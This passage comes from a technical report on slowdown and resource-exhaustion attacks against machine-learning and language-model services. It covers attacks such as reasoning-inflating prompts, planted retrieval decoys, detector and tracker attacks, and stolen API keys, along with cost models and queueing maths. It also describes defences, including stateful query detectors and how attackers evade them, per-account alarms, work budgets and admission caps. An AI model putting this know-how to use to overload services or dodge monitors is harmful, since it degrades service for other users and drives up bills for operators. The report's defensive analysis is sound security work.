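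Other methods need less knowledge of the target. Gu and colleagues describe *Steal Now and Attack Later*, in which attackers first collect reusable picture components and later combine them into pictures that make detectors report many false objects. The pictures worked on several common detectors and on Google's commercial Vision API, and each cost less than a dollar to make. The study counted false objects but did not time Google's service, so it is unclear whether the pictures slowed it. The searches on commercial language models and on Microsoft's translation service are stronger evidence that an outsider can find inputs that take a lot of computation, because those researchers measured reply length or response time.

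Another limitation of the older research is that newer detectors no longer use NMS. *TrackFlood* (2026) instead targets the tracker, the program that follows objects from one video frame to the next. Gu and colleagues report that the detector's speed hardly changed on an Nvidia Jetson computer. With faint changes to the picture, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with one common tracker and never missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong, one system took up to 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. Removing NMS therefore moved the weakness to the tracker, but exploiting it required much more visible changes.

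Gu and colleagues know of only isolated independent tests outside this family of attacks, including one that could not reproduce the original sponge results on image classifiers. EVADE did not test language models, but it gives good reason to treat a published slowdown as a result for one attack, one model and one configuration until somebody has repeated it elsewhere.

### Whether real attackers would bother

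Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers usually defeat machine-learning systems by guessing or using simple tricks. They reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent tested only neural networks and 80 percent used standard benchmarks. A deployed model, however, is usually one part of a larger system whose design outsiders don't know.

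They also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who looks at cybercrime as a business. In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common mark that defenders could recognise, not optimising an adversarial example. Criminals already had plenty of other ways to evade detection, so Berlin saw little reason to give this one priority.

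The paper's case studies are about people trying to get spam or phishing pages past a filter, so they don't measure how often anyone tries to slow a model down. Attackers who prefer simple methods could still do so, because some slowdowns need no optimisation. Competition mathematics problems had much of the effect of the ReasoningBomb puzzles, so an attacker could start with hard questions that anyone can find, and the requests would look like a student's homework.

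A flood of requests is simpler still and requires no knowledge of the model. Crafted inputs need fewer requests, but that matters only if something stops the attacker from sending more. A criminal who already controls thousands of hijacked computers may have no use for crafted inputs.

### Attacks that nobody recognises or reports

A provider can take weeks to recognise a fault in its own service. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and the company began investigating only in late August. It found three infrastructure bugs, which affected the quality of answers and involved no attacker. A slowdown caused by unusual prompts could be just as hard to recognise.

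Companies also publish few details. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's remark that "We don't typically share this level of technical detail about our infrastructure". A provider that found an effective slow input would have another reason not to publish details, since a precise description could help others repeat the attack.

These points make the lack of known incidents weaker evidence that attacks don't occur, but they are not evidence that hidden attacks exist. They apply less to a complete outage lasting hours, because engineers would investigate it closely and large customers would expect the provider to explain it.

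### Who pays for the extra work

Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting failed attempts. The total cost of a campaign is then

C = F + N × c / q

where F is the cost of crafting, N is the number of working requests the attacker needs, c is the cost of sending one, and q is the share of attempts that work. If only one request in five works, the attacker pays for five to get one.

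Crafting an input is often cheap. The ThinkTrap searches cost less than 50 cents per model. However, the crafting cost, F, is a one-time cost only while the input keeps working. If the input transfers poorly, the attacker must pay F again for each new model, and a cache of earlier results can force the attacker to keep crafting new inputs.

The cost per request depends on who pays. In this invented example, a language model produces 50 tokens per second for each request and costs $10 per million tokens. An ordinary answer has 1,000 tokens, and an answer to an attack has 20,000. Charges for the prompt are small enough to ignore.

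A paying customer spends 1 cent on an ordinary answer and 20 cents on an attack answer. Keeping 1,000 requests in progress for an hour takes 180 million tokens, which cost $1,800 with either kind. The attack needs 9,000 requests instead of 180,000, which makes it much less conspicuous but no cheaper. The provider also earns money from every token. A customer can do more harm than the price reflects only when the price doesn't follow the work, for example if a service charges by the picture and one picture can create hundreds of jobs, or when requests hold scarce memory, as in the Fill and Squeeze attack.

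An attacker using free accounts pays no usage fees, but the provider limits how much each account can be used. Suppose each account can send 20 messages a day. Producing 180 million tokens would take 9,000 accounts with ordinary answers, but only 450 with the longer answers the attack produces. If the provider limited tokens instead of messages, the attack would not reduce the number of accounts needed. The main expense is creating and maintaining accounts that the provider doesn't recognise as belonging to one person.

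When a thief uses a stolen key, the provider bills the key's owner. Long answers use up the owner's quota or budget in fewer requests, so the owner may lose access even if the provider's other customers notice nothing. But the thief can also sell access to the model, as the LLMjacking cases show. Using the key to generate useless answers gives up that income and may lead the owner to cancel the key sooner, which is a plausible reason for thieves not to do it unless they want to hurt a particular company.

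**A planted document** costs the attacker nothing once it is in place, because other people's requests retrieve it. If it adds 13,000 tokens to each of 1,000 requests a day, the extra bill is $130 a day. Spread evenly over the day, that is about 150 tokens per second, the same as three requests in progress. The expense would be annoying for a small company, but the load would hardly slow a large service. The attacker also can't choose when people retrieve the document, which makes it hard to overload a service at a particular moment.

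| Access | Who pays per request | Main limit on the attacker | What crafting saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid account | Attacker | Money | Requests, but usually not money |
| Free accounts | Provider | Number of accounts and their allowances | Accounts, if the allowance counts messages |
| Stolen key | Key's owner | Quota, and time until discovery | Requests |
| Planted document | Operator or user of the application | How often people retrieve it | Retrievals needed for the same bill |

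Defenders also have to judge whether protection is worthwhile. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning* multiplies the probability of an attack by the harm it would cause. In its example, a model is right 95 percent of the time and 1 percent of its inputs are adversarial. Replacing it with a model that resists attacks is worthwhile only if the new model is at least 94.05 percent accurate. This threshold doesn't account for training the new model, which can take more than 100 times as much computation. The example also assumes that an adversarial error does no more harm than an ordinary one. That assumption fails when one request delays hundreds of others, so a rare slowdown attack could justify more protection than an equally rare attack that causes a wrong label.

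### How much spare capacity an attack must use up

A service with a normal load of ρ has a fraction 1 − ρ of its capacity to spare. If a share p of its requests become a times as expensive while the total number stays the same, the load rises to ρ(1 + p(a − 1)). It reaches 1, the point at which the queue starts to grow without limit, when

p = (1/ρ − 1) / (a − 1)

The table shows this share for several loads and amplification factors:

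| Normal load | 5 times the work | 20 times the work | 60 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.09% |

A service that is already almost full can therefore fail under a small share of fairly mild attack requests, while a half-empty one can absorb many more. Larger providers also cost more to overload. Suppose a large provider can produce 2 million tokens per second and normally uses half of that. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, an attacker who pays by the token would have to spend $36,000 an hour to use up the other half. For a small company with a spare capacity of 1,000 tokens per second, the amount is $36 an hour. These are upper estimates for an attacker who only wants to cause delays, because users already face long waits before the load reaches 1, and memory can run out earlier.

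### When a slowdown becomes a failure

Gu and colleagues also derive how much an attack must slow one stage before a single request misses its deadline. If the request normally takes time T, the deadline is D, and the stage accounts for a share f of the normal time, the stage must take more than

A = 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

times as long. Suppose a request normally takes half a second and the customer's program gives up after two. If the attacked stage takes 60 percent of the time, it has to become more than 6 times as slow. If it takes 5 percent, it has to become more than 61 times as slow. In *SlowTrack*, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, the tracking stage slowed 454-fold on average but the whole system only 28-fold, which is what the formula for combined stages predicts if tracking normally takes about 6 percent of the time.

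Limits on boxes or output tokens may keep an attack from reaching the necessary factor, and a timeout may turn the delay into an error. Customers' retries can then determine whether the service recovers. If every program retries a failed request three times and those retries also fail, demand quadruples without further action by the attacker. Similarly, in Azure's February outage, retries helped keep the identity service overloaded despite the added capacity.

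A backlog also outlasts the attack that caused it. In the first section's example, an hour at a load of 1.09 left more than five minutes of unfinished work. A server can reduce a backlog only with its spare capacity, so clearing this one takes about 11 minutes if the load returns to 0.5, and almost an hour if it returns only to 0.9.

The damage depends on what the surrounding system does with a late answer. An overnight job that translates documents can wait several minutes without anyone noticing. A shop that checks payments for fraud may have to either refuse every customer whose check is late or let the payments through. If it lets them through, an attacker can bypass the fraud check by slowing the model.

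## What monitoring would detect, and where limits must do the work

An attack on a cloud model can have four stages: crafting inputs offline, testing them on the live service, searching for better ones there, and causing the disruption. Monitoring works best when the attacker has to break in or send many requests. A short series of valid requests that use a lot of computing resources is much harder to recognise, so the operator also needs limits that apply to every request, suspicious or not.

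### Access to the model and its data

Attackers who craft adversarial inputs offline may leave no traffic for the operator to see. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warned of this in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, their guidance for Microsoft, about a year before the company published the Azure exercise.

The first chance to detect an attack therefore comes when someone obtains the model or its training data. It helps to record which account opened the files, from where, how much it copied and whether it had opened them before. Few people have a reason to read a training set, so these events are much easier to monitor than queries to the model. If only six engineers and one training program normally open the files, an alert about any other reader will rarely be a false alarm.

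In the exercise Anderson described, anyone could read the data, so one more reader would not have stood out. Restricting access would have blocked the team and made detection easier, because a refused attempt is a clear signal. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, guidance from a non-profit security organisation, recommends strong access controls on model repositories and training environments for language-model applications.

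An attacker who downloads a public model never touches these files and leaves a record only with the company that hosts the download. An employee whose job includes reading the training data would look normal unless they copied an unusual amount.

### A few test requests

Marshall and colleagues recommend a minimum time between calls to slow down attacks that need many attempts. With one second between calls, a search of 1,000 queries takes at least about 17 minutes. The delay is almost useless against verification, which may take only a handful of requests, since five test requests take only about four seconds.

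Marshall and colleagues also suggest raising an alert when several classifiers disagree strongly about an input, especially if the inputs come from one user or a small group. A placement service could similarly compare two independent forecasts of each job's resource use. An input crafted using a copy of one model might not mislead the other. But running the second model would take more compute, and the two would sometimes disagree about unusual but legitimate requests.

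Even if nobody notices the tests when they happen, investigators can search the logs after a disruption for earlier requests that resemble the harmful ones and find the account that sent them first. This works only if the operator keeps the logs long enough, since an attacker can wait weeks between testing an input and using it.

### Detecting a search by its similar queries

An attacker who crafts inputs on the live service usually sends a long series of small variations. Stateful detection looks for such a series instead of judging each input separately. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The service stores earlier queries, extracts the main features of each new query and compares them with those of the stored queries. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service rejects the query or bans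 the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner described an early version in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector uses a small neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, with similar numbers for pictures that look alike. For each new picture, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar pictures from the same account. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1 percent of ordinary training pictures would trigger it.

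They assumed that the service closes an account after each alarm and the attacker continues from a new one. The number of alarms is then the number of accounts the attacker needs to craft one adversarial picture:

| Search method | Success rate | Average queries | Average alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the gradient from many queries | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Following the boundary between two labels | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
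| Gradient estimate, with altered brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Gradient estimate, with a learned disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The first two searches triggered an alarm about once every 51 queries. That is the highest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures and clears the account's history after each alarm. In the last two rows, the attacker altered each picture to make the pictures look less alike. The most effective alteration still required 97 accounts on average.

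An attacker with one account could avoid alarms by sending unrelated pictures until the suspicious ones dropped out of the history. Chen and colleagues estimated that, with a history of 10,000 queries, sending these extra pictures would raise the cost of one adversarial picture from about $20 to $1,500 at Google's prices at the time.

The detector keeps a separate history for each account, so it cannot catch an attacker who can open accounts freely. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares queries from all accounts. Comparing them directly would be far too slow, since checking one photograph against a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on the researchers' server.

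Blacklight instead gives each picture a compact fingerprint. It rounds the colour values so that tiny changes disappear, divides the picture into overlapping segments, and turns each segment into a hash, a code that cannot feasibly be reversed. The 50 numerically largest hashes form the fingerprint. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values and yields 3,053 segments of 20 values each. Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so the fingerprint stays almost the same. Blacklight also includes a secret random value when calculating each hash, so attackers cannot calculate the fingerprints in advance.

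Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and the boundary-following attack after fewer than 40 on average. It rejected every query it flagged but closed no accounts, so each false alarm denied a customer one answer. It flagged more than 90 percent of the queries in every attack except the boundary-following one, and no attack succeeded. The earlier detector flagged less than 2 percent of queries, consistent with one alarm per 51 queries, and attackers who continued despite the alarms succeeded 78 to 100 percent of the time.

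### What similarity checks miss

Later attacks exploit these detectors' fast comparison, which only approximates what people mean by similar. An attacker can look for similar pictures with different fingerprints. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, built such an attack against Blacklight. Other attackers adjust the size of their changes until the queries no longer trigger the alarm. A stricter threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more ordinary customers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar too, and a security camera sends nearly identical pictures all day.

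Lee and colleagues added a second check to distinguish attacks from ordinary camera footage. In an attacker's search, each query depends on the model's answers to earlier ones, so the model's label probabilities are related over time. The team expected no such relation in ordinary footage. In one set of tests, their detector found every attack sequence and wrongly flagged at most 6 percent of harmless sequences, while other leading detectors found 97 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 42 percent of harmless sequences. Six percent is still a lot for a large service, since 10,000 harmless sequences a day could produce up to 600 false alarms.

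All these tests concerned image classifiers and wrong labels. None tried to slow a service down, so they provide only indirect evidence about availability attacks. Similarity between requests is also likely to be less informative for language models, because many applications put the same long instructions before every user's question. Requests to a placement service are often identical for legitimate reasons too, such as a customer starting the same container every morning.

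A search for slow inputs should leave another trace, because later requests tend to need more computation than earlier ones. An operator could look for accounts whose computation per request keeps rising while the requests stay about the same size. A very short search would still escape detection. The smallest ThinkTrap budget allowed as few as two full-length replies, but the detector by Chen and colleagues needs 50 earlier queries.

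### Signals during the disruption

Once the disruption begins, the best signal depends on how the attack creates work. Most of these signals also have harmless explanations:

| Effect of the attack | What to measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs on the wrong host | Actual resource use compared with the forecast | A customer's program has become busier |
| Easy inputs go to a large model | Share of requests forwarded | Bad light or unfamiliar subjects |
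| Longer answers | Output tokens per input token, and share of answers that reach the limit | Harder questions |
| Many jobs from one picture | Jobs per picture | A crowded scene |
| An agent repeats its work | Calls and tokens per task | A difficult task |
| Shared memory fills up | Cache occupancy and preemptions | A busy hour |

No single measure detects every kind of attack. Consider the ratio of output tokens to input tokens. A harmless 20-token request for a story can produce 2,000 tokens, a ratio of 100. A decoy planted in a 5,000-token document that accompanies a question can trigger 13,000 extra reasoning tokens, but the ratio is still below 3. An alarm based only on this ratio would flag the story request and miss the decoy. The operator also has to count hidden reasoning tokens and compare each request with others of the same kind.

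The share of answers that reach the output limit is simpler to interpret. If it normally stays near 0.5 percent and suddenly rises to 3 percent, something has changed, even if the average length has barely moved. But an attack that produces answers just short of the limit would not raise this share, so operators should also watch the distribution of lengths.

High cache occupancy is normal on an efficient server. It is more suspicious when preemptions rise without a matching rise in requests, particularly if a few accounts hold most of the memory. To monitor a placement model, the operator can compare actual with predicted resource use across all of an account's containers on a host. One container using twice its forecast is weak evidence of an attack, and even eight may be running the same busy program. The scheduler can still move them without evidence that the customer meant harm.

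Gu and colleagues recommend recording P50, the response time that half of requests stay within, along with P95 and P99. If P99 rises while P50 stays flat, a small group of requests has slowed down. These measures confirm that a slowdown is affecting customers but do not identify its cause. To find the cause, the operator needs to link the delayed requests to the machine they ran on, the other requests on that machine and the accounts that sent them. Cost per account is useful here because it combines tokens, forwarded pictures and processor time in one figure.

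### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It flags 95 attacks and 9,999 ordinary requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If analysts spent five minutes on each alarm, a day's alarms would take about 841 hours to review, or eight hours each for about 105 analysts.

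In general, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of requests that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few attacks:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
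| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would add only five real alarms, and even 95 percent may be optimistic. Gu and colleagues report that the plain-language ReasoningBomb puzzles got past three detectors between 98.4 and 99.8 percent of the time. One detector examined the input, another the output and the third both.

A false alarm matters less if the response is mild. Moving flagged requests to a slower queue would delay 1 percent of ordinary requests, which many services could accept. Closing the account after each alarm would lock out legitimate customers. Attackers can also overload a monitoring model that has to check every request.

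### Why totals per account help

False alarms are easier to handle when the operator counts alarms per account. Suppose that 9,999 ordinary accounts send 100 requests a day each, and one attacker's account sends all 100 malicious requests. With the same detector, an ordinary account triggers one false alarm a day on average, while the attacker's account triggers about 95 correct ones. If the operator investigates only accounts with at least ten alarms in a day, and false alarms are independent of each other, the whole service would see an ordinary account flagged for investigation about once every three and a half years.

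In practice, false alarms are not independent. A mathematician who asks hard questions all day may set off the detector repeatedly, so the true rate would be higher. The operator could reduce this problem by comparing each account with its own past usage or with the accounts of customers who do similar work.

Alarm totals per account are much less useful when an attacker uses several accounts. If 20 accounts send five malicious requests each, none can reach the threshold of ten alarms from those requests. Lowering the threshold to five would catch about 15 of the 20 accounts but also flag about 34 ordinary accounts every day.

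Counting tokens per account has the same weakness. Suppose an ordinary request uses 1,000 tokens, a malicious one uses 20,000, and an ordinary account uses 100,000 a day. An attacker who uses 2 million tokens a day from a single account is easy to spot. If the attacker splits the same requests across 20 accounts, five on each, every account uses the ordinary 100,000. The average number of tokens per request would still look unusual, at 20 times the normal level, unless the attacker added ordinary requests to each account.

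The operator can look for links between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar network addresses or requests that arrive together. These links also occur in a university or office where many people share a connection. Linking is most useful after the operator has found a slowdown, because investigators can then examine a short period and a particular group of machines.

In this example, the attacks use 2 million tokens out of a daily total of about a billion, so they would barely change the service's overall usage. The same 100 requests could still fill one server's memory if they arrived there together. Service-wide totals can therefore look normal during a serious local disruption.

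### What guidance and products offer

OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications ends with "Unbounded Consumption", which covers floods of requests, excessive bills, resource-intensive queries and the copying of a model through its API. Some of OWASP's recommendations would help much more than others against crafted inputs. Limits on input size stop very long prompts but not short ones that cause long answers, and limits on the number of requests barely affect an attack that needs only a few. Timeouts and limits on the resources that one user or request can take directly restrict the extra work that crafted inputs cause. OWASP also recommends limiting queued actions, monitoring for unusual resource use and keeping part of the service running under heavy load, but it suggests no specific thresholds.

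OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. The security company Citadelo compared it with the earlier edition in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and found that unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, the biggest climb on the list. Citadelo advises that request limits are not enough by themselves and recommends adding cost controls that count tokens, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it loops or delegates too many times.

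The higher rank does not mean that attackers now often craft slow inputs. Expert votes still determine most of the ranking, and incident data counts for only a quarter. The entry also covers several kinds of overuse, so its rank does not show how common any one of them is. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Citadelo attributes its low count mostly to heavy investment in preventing it.

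Microsoft sells a monitoring product, Defender for AI, for language models that run on Azure. anas_hadidi (2025), in *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts*, describes two alerts for a "wallet attack", which tries to run up a customer's bill:

- "Recurring requests" looks for large numbers of identical requests to the same AI resource.
- "Volume anomaly" looks for numbers of requests and responses that don't fit the resource's history.

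The first alert could detect someone replaying one prepared input many times. Neither alert's description mentions the time or computation a request takes. In an attack like the first section's queue example, the requests can differ and their number does not change, so neither alert clearly applies. An operator would also have to measure tokens and running time.

Two other alerts could help indirectly. One reports changes in how users reach a resource, such as new network addresses or login methods, which may reveal a stolen key. The other reports unexpected tool calls by an agent. It might catch an agent stuck in a loop, although the alert's description refers to unusual calls in general, not to the number of calls. For wallet attacks, anas_hadidi recommends quotas, strict usage caps and rate limits.

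An application often sends all its users' questions through one account with the model provider. If one user attacks, the provider may see only that the application has become expensive. Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, explains that alerts can include the end user's identity, network address and application name if the application passes them on. An analyst can then find the attacker instead of shutting out every user. The accompanying test program simulates jailbreaks, phishing links and suspicious client software, but not wallet attacks, so a team that relies on alerts for wallet attacks would have to design its own test.

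Agents make this harder because one task can involve dozens of model calls. Microsoft points out that most cost controls sit in a gateway that checks each call separately, and that the bill arrives too late to prevent overspending. It recommends tagging every call with the task it belongs to and acting while the task is still running.

### How much a work budget can prevent

A work budget limits the computation that one request or account can use. Unlike a detector, it applies whether or not an input seems malicious, so attackers can't evade it by disguising their inputs. Gu and colleagues point out that it also restricts ordinary requests that need more computation than the budget allows. The operator controls this effect by choosing the limit, whereas attackers can keep working to lower a detector's accuracy.

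The queue example from the first section, in which 1 percent of requests take 6 seconds instead of 0.1, illustrates the effect. The following table assumes that the server stops each request at a time limit and that nobody retries:

| Time limit per request | Mean wait with 1% attack requests | Attack share at which the load reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 4.5 s | 1.7% |
| 2 s | 0.31 s | 5.3% |
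| 1 s | 0.11 s | 11% |
| 0.5 s | 0.06 s | 25% |

Without an attack, the mean wait is 0.05 seconds, so the strictest limit removes nearly all the delay. It also means the attacker has to send a quarter of all requests instead of one in sixty. That is much easier to notice, so a limit can make monitoring work better too.

A per-account limit has to take effect before the work is finished. Suppose an account may use 100,000 tokens per minute, and each answer may be up to 16,000 tokens long. If the service deducts tokens only when an answer ends, a customer can start 100 requests at once and use up to 1.6 million tokens before the first deduction. The service can instead reserve the maximum when each request starts and return any unused tokens when it ends. With a prompt of 500 tokens, each request reserves 16,500, so only six can run at a time.

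This is inconvenient for a customer whose answers are only 400 tokens long, since the service would still allow just six requests at once. If the customer sets the maximum answer length to 500 tokens, each request reserves 1,000 tokens and 100 can run at once, so customers would have a reason to declare how much they need.

The unit in which a limit is set also matters. The endless program in the MathGPT case used few tokens but all of the host's processor time. A long conversation can hold memory while producing very little text. A service may therefore need separate limits on tokens, processor time and the amount of memory held over time.

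Only software that counts tokens and stops the model can guarantee a maximum output length. Gu and colleagues describe a method that instructs the model to reason concisely, which shortened answers by about 48 percent with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Such an instruction can save money on ordinary traffic, but the model may not follow it and an attacker may override it. Training a model to write less doesn't guarantee a maximum either.

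### Limiting the input to a stage or its output

A limit protects a stage only if it applies before the heavy computation begins. In an object detector, for example, the duplicate check may receive 19,000 candidate boxes. Checking every pair takes about 180 million comparisons. If the operator admits only the 1,000 most confident boxes, the maximum falls to about 500,000. Gu and colleagues call this limit an admission cap. An emission cap, such as the ten-detection limit in the EVADE tests, applies only to the results.

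An emission cap can save work if the program stops as soon as it has enough results. A duplicate check that stops after keeping ten boxes would need at most about 190,000 comparisons, in addition to sorting the boxes by confidence. According to Gu and colleagues, common software for the YOLO detectors does not stop early.

Capping a language model's output tokens limits work in the decode phase but not in prefill, so long prompts and retrieved documents need a separate limit.

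TrackShield, a defence for object trackers, is one of the few admission caps that researchers have tested against a published slowdown attack. It limits the objects that enter each matching step, using the 99th percentile of ordinary traffic as the maximum. A separate monitor tightens the controls when the counts look abnormal. The results come from a test against SlowTrack on a small Nvidia computer:

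| Protection | Time for the tracking stage |
|---|---|
| None | 139.90 ms |
| Limits only | 12.62 ms |
| Limits and monitor | 6.27 ms |

The limits accounted for most of the reduction in processing time, and the monitor roughly halved the time that remained. Together they reduced the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100 to 0.7 percent. However, the most sensitive monitor setting also reacted to harmless scenes, which cut a standard measure of tracking accuracy on ordinary video from 57 to 15. The test did not include an attacker who had adapted to the defence.

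A second test used a different tracker, which identified each object before the limited step. Under attack, identification took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed, so the limit could not help. Attackers can also stay within the limit at every stage and still cause a large total amount of work. Gu and colleagues conclude that limits on individual stages need to be paired with a running total of the work a request has caused across all stages.

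A timeout is the final limit on the whole request, but it can discard other customers' work. The YOLO software, for example, can abandon the remaining pictures in a batch when time runs out. If a cloud service put several customers' pictures in one batch, an attacker's slow picture could make the others lose their results. The service would have to retry the abandoned pictures separately or give each customer separate batches.

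### Separate queues for separate customers

Separate queues prevent one customer from placing hundreds of requests ahead of everyone else, but the rule for choosing the next request is just as important. Suppose ten customers always have requests waiting. Nine customers' requests take 0.1 seconds each, and the tenth's take 6 seconds each. If the server takes one request from each queue in turn, every round lasts 6.9 seconds and the tenth customer gets 87 percent of the server's time.

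If the server divides time equally instead, the tenth customer gets 10 percent, or one 6-second request per minute. Anyone who arrives while that request is running has to wait, unless the server can pause it. A language-model server can pause a request between tokens, but fair queues also need memory limits.

Giving each customer separate hardware would provide stronger protection, but requests would take much longer if total capacity stayed the same. Suppose an operator replaces one shared server with ten servers that are each a tenth as fast, and sends a tenth of the traffic to each. Every request then takes ten times as long to process, and by the queue formula, the mean wait is also ten times as long. In the example without an attack, the average total time would rise from 0.15 to 1.5 seconds. Shared hardware is efficient because one customer can use capacity that another leaves idle.

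A compromise is to reserve a little capacity for each customer group and share the rest. The reserved capacity keeps a minimum service running during an attack, and the shared capacity handles ordinary peaks. The GateDrain simulation used a similar arrangement, but the shared limit it needed for unknown clients rejected about half of their legitimate images.

### Who pays for the limits

Every limit affects some honest customers. If an operator sets a limit at the 99th percentile of ordinary requests, 1 percent of them will exceed it. On a service with a million requests a day, that limit would interrupt about 10,000 ordinary requests to contain 100 malicious ones. These numbers are nearly the same as in the detector example, but a limit is likely to affect the same customers every day. A company that translates long contracts may hit it constantly, while most customers never do.

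A token limit is also stricter for languages whose text the tokeniser splits into more pieces. Fixed limits can cut off legitimate reasoning, so Gu and colleagues prefer limits that vary with the difficulty of the task. But these limits again depend on a judgement, this time of difficulty, that an attacker may be able to influence.

The operator can make limits less harmful by tightening them only when capacity is short. On an idle server, a 16,000-token answer delays nobody, so the main reason to stop it is cost. When the load passes 80 percent, the service could lower the limit for new requests to 4,000 tokens and move requests that need more to a separate queue. Customers with long documents would wait, but they would still get complete answers.

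Heavy users could also verify their identity and arrange a higher allowance in advance, based on their past use. The operator would then know whom to contact if their resource use suddenly rose. But an attacker with stolen credentials would get the same allowance, so even trusted accounts need a maximum.
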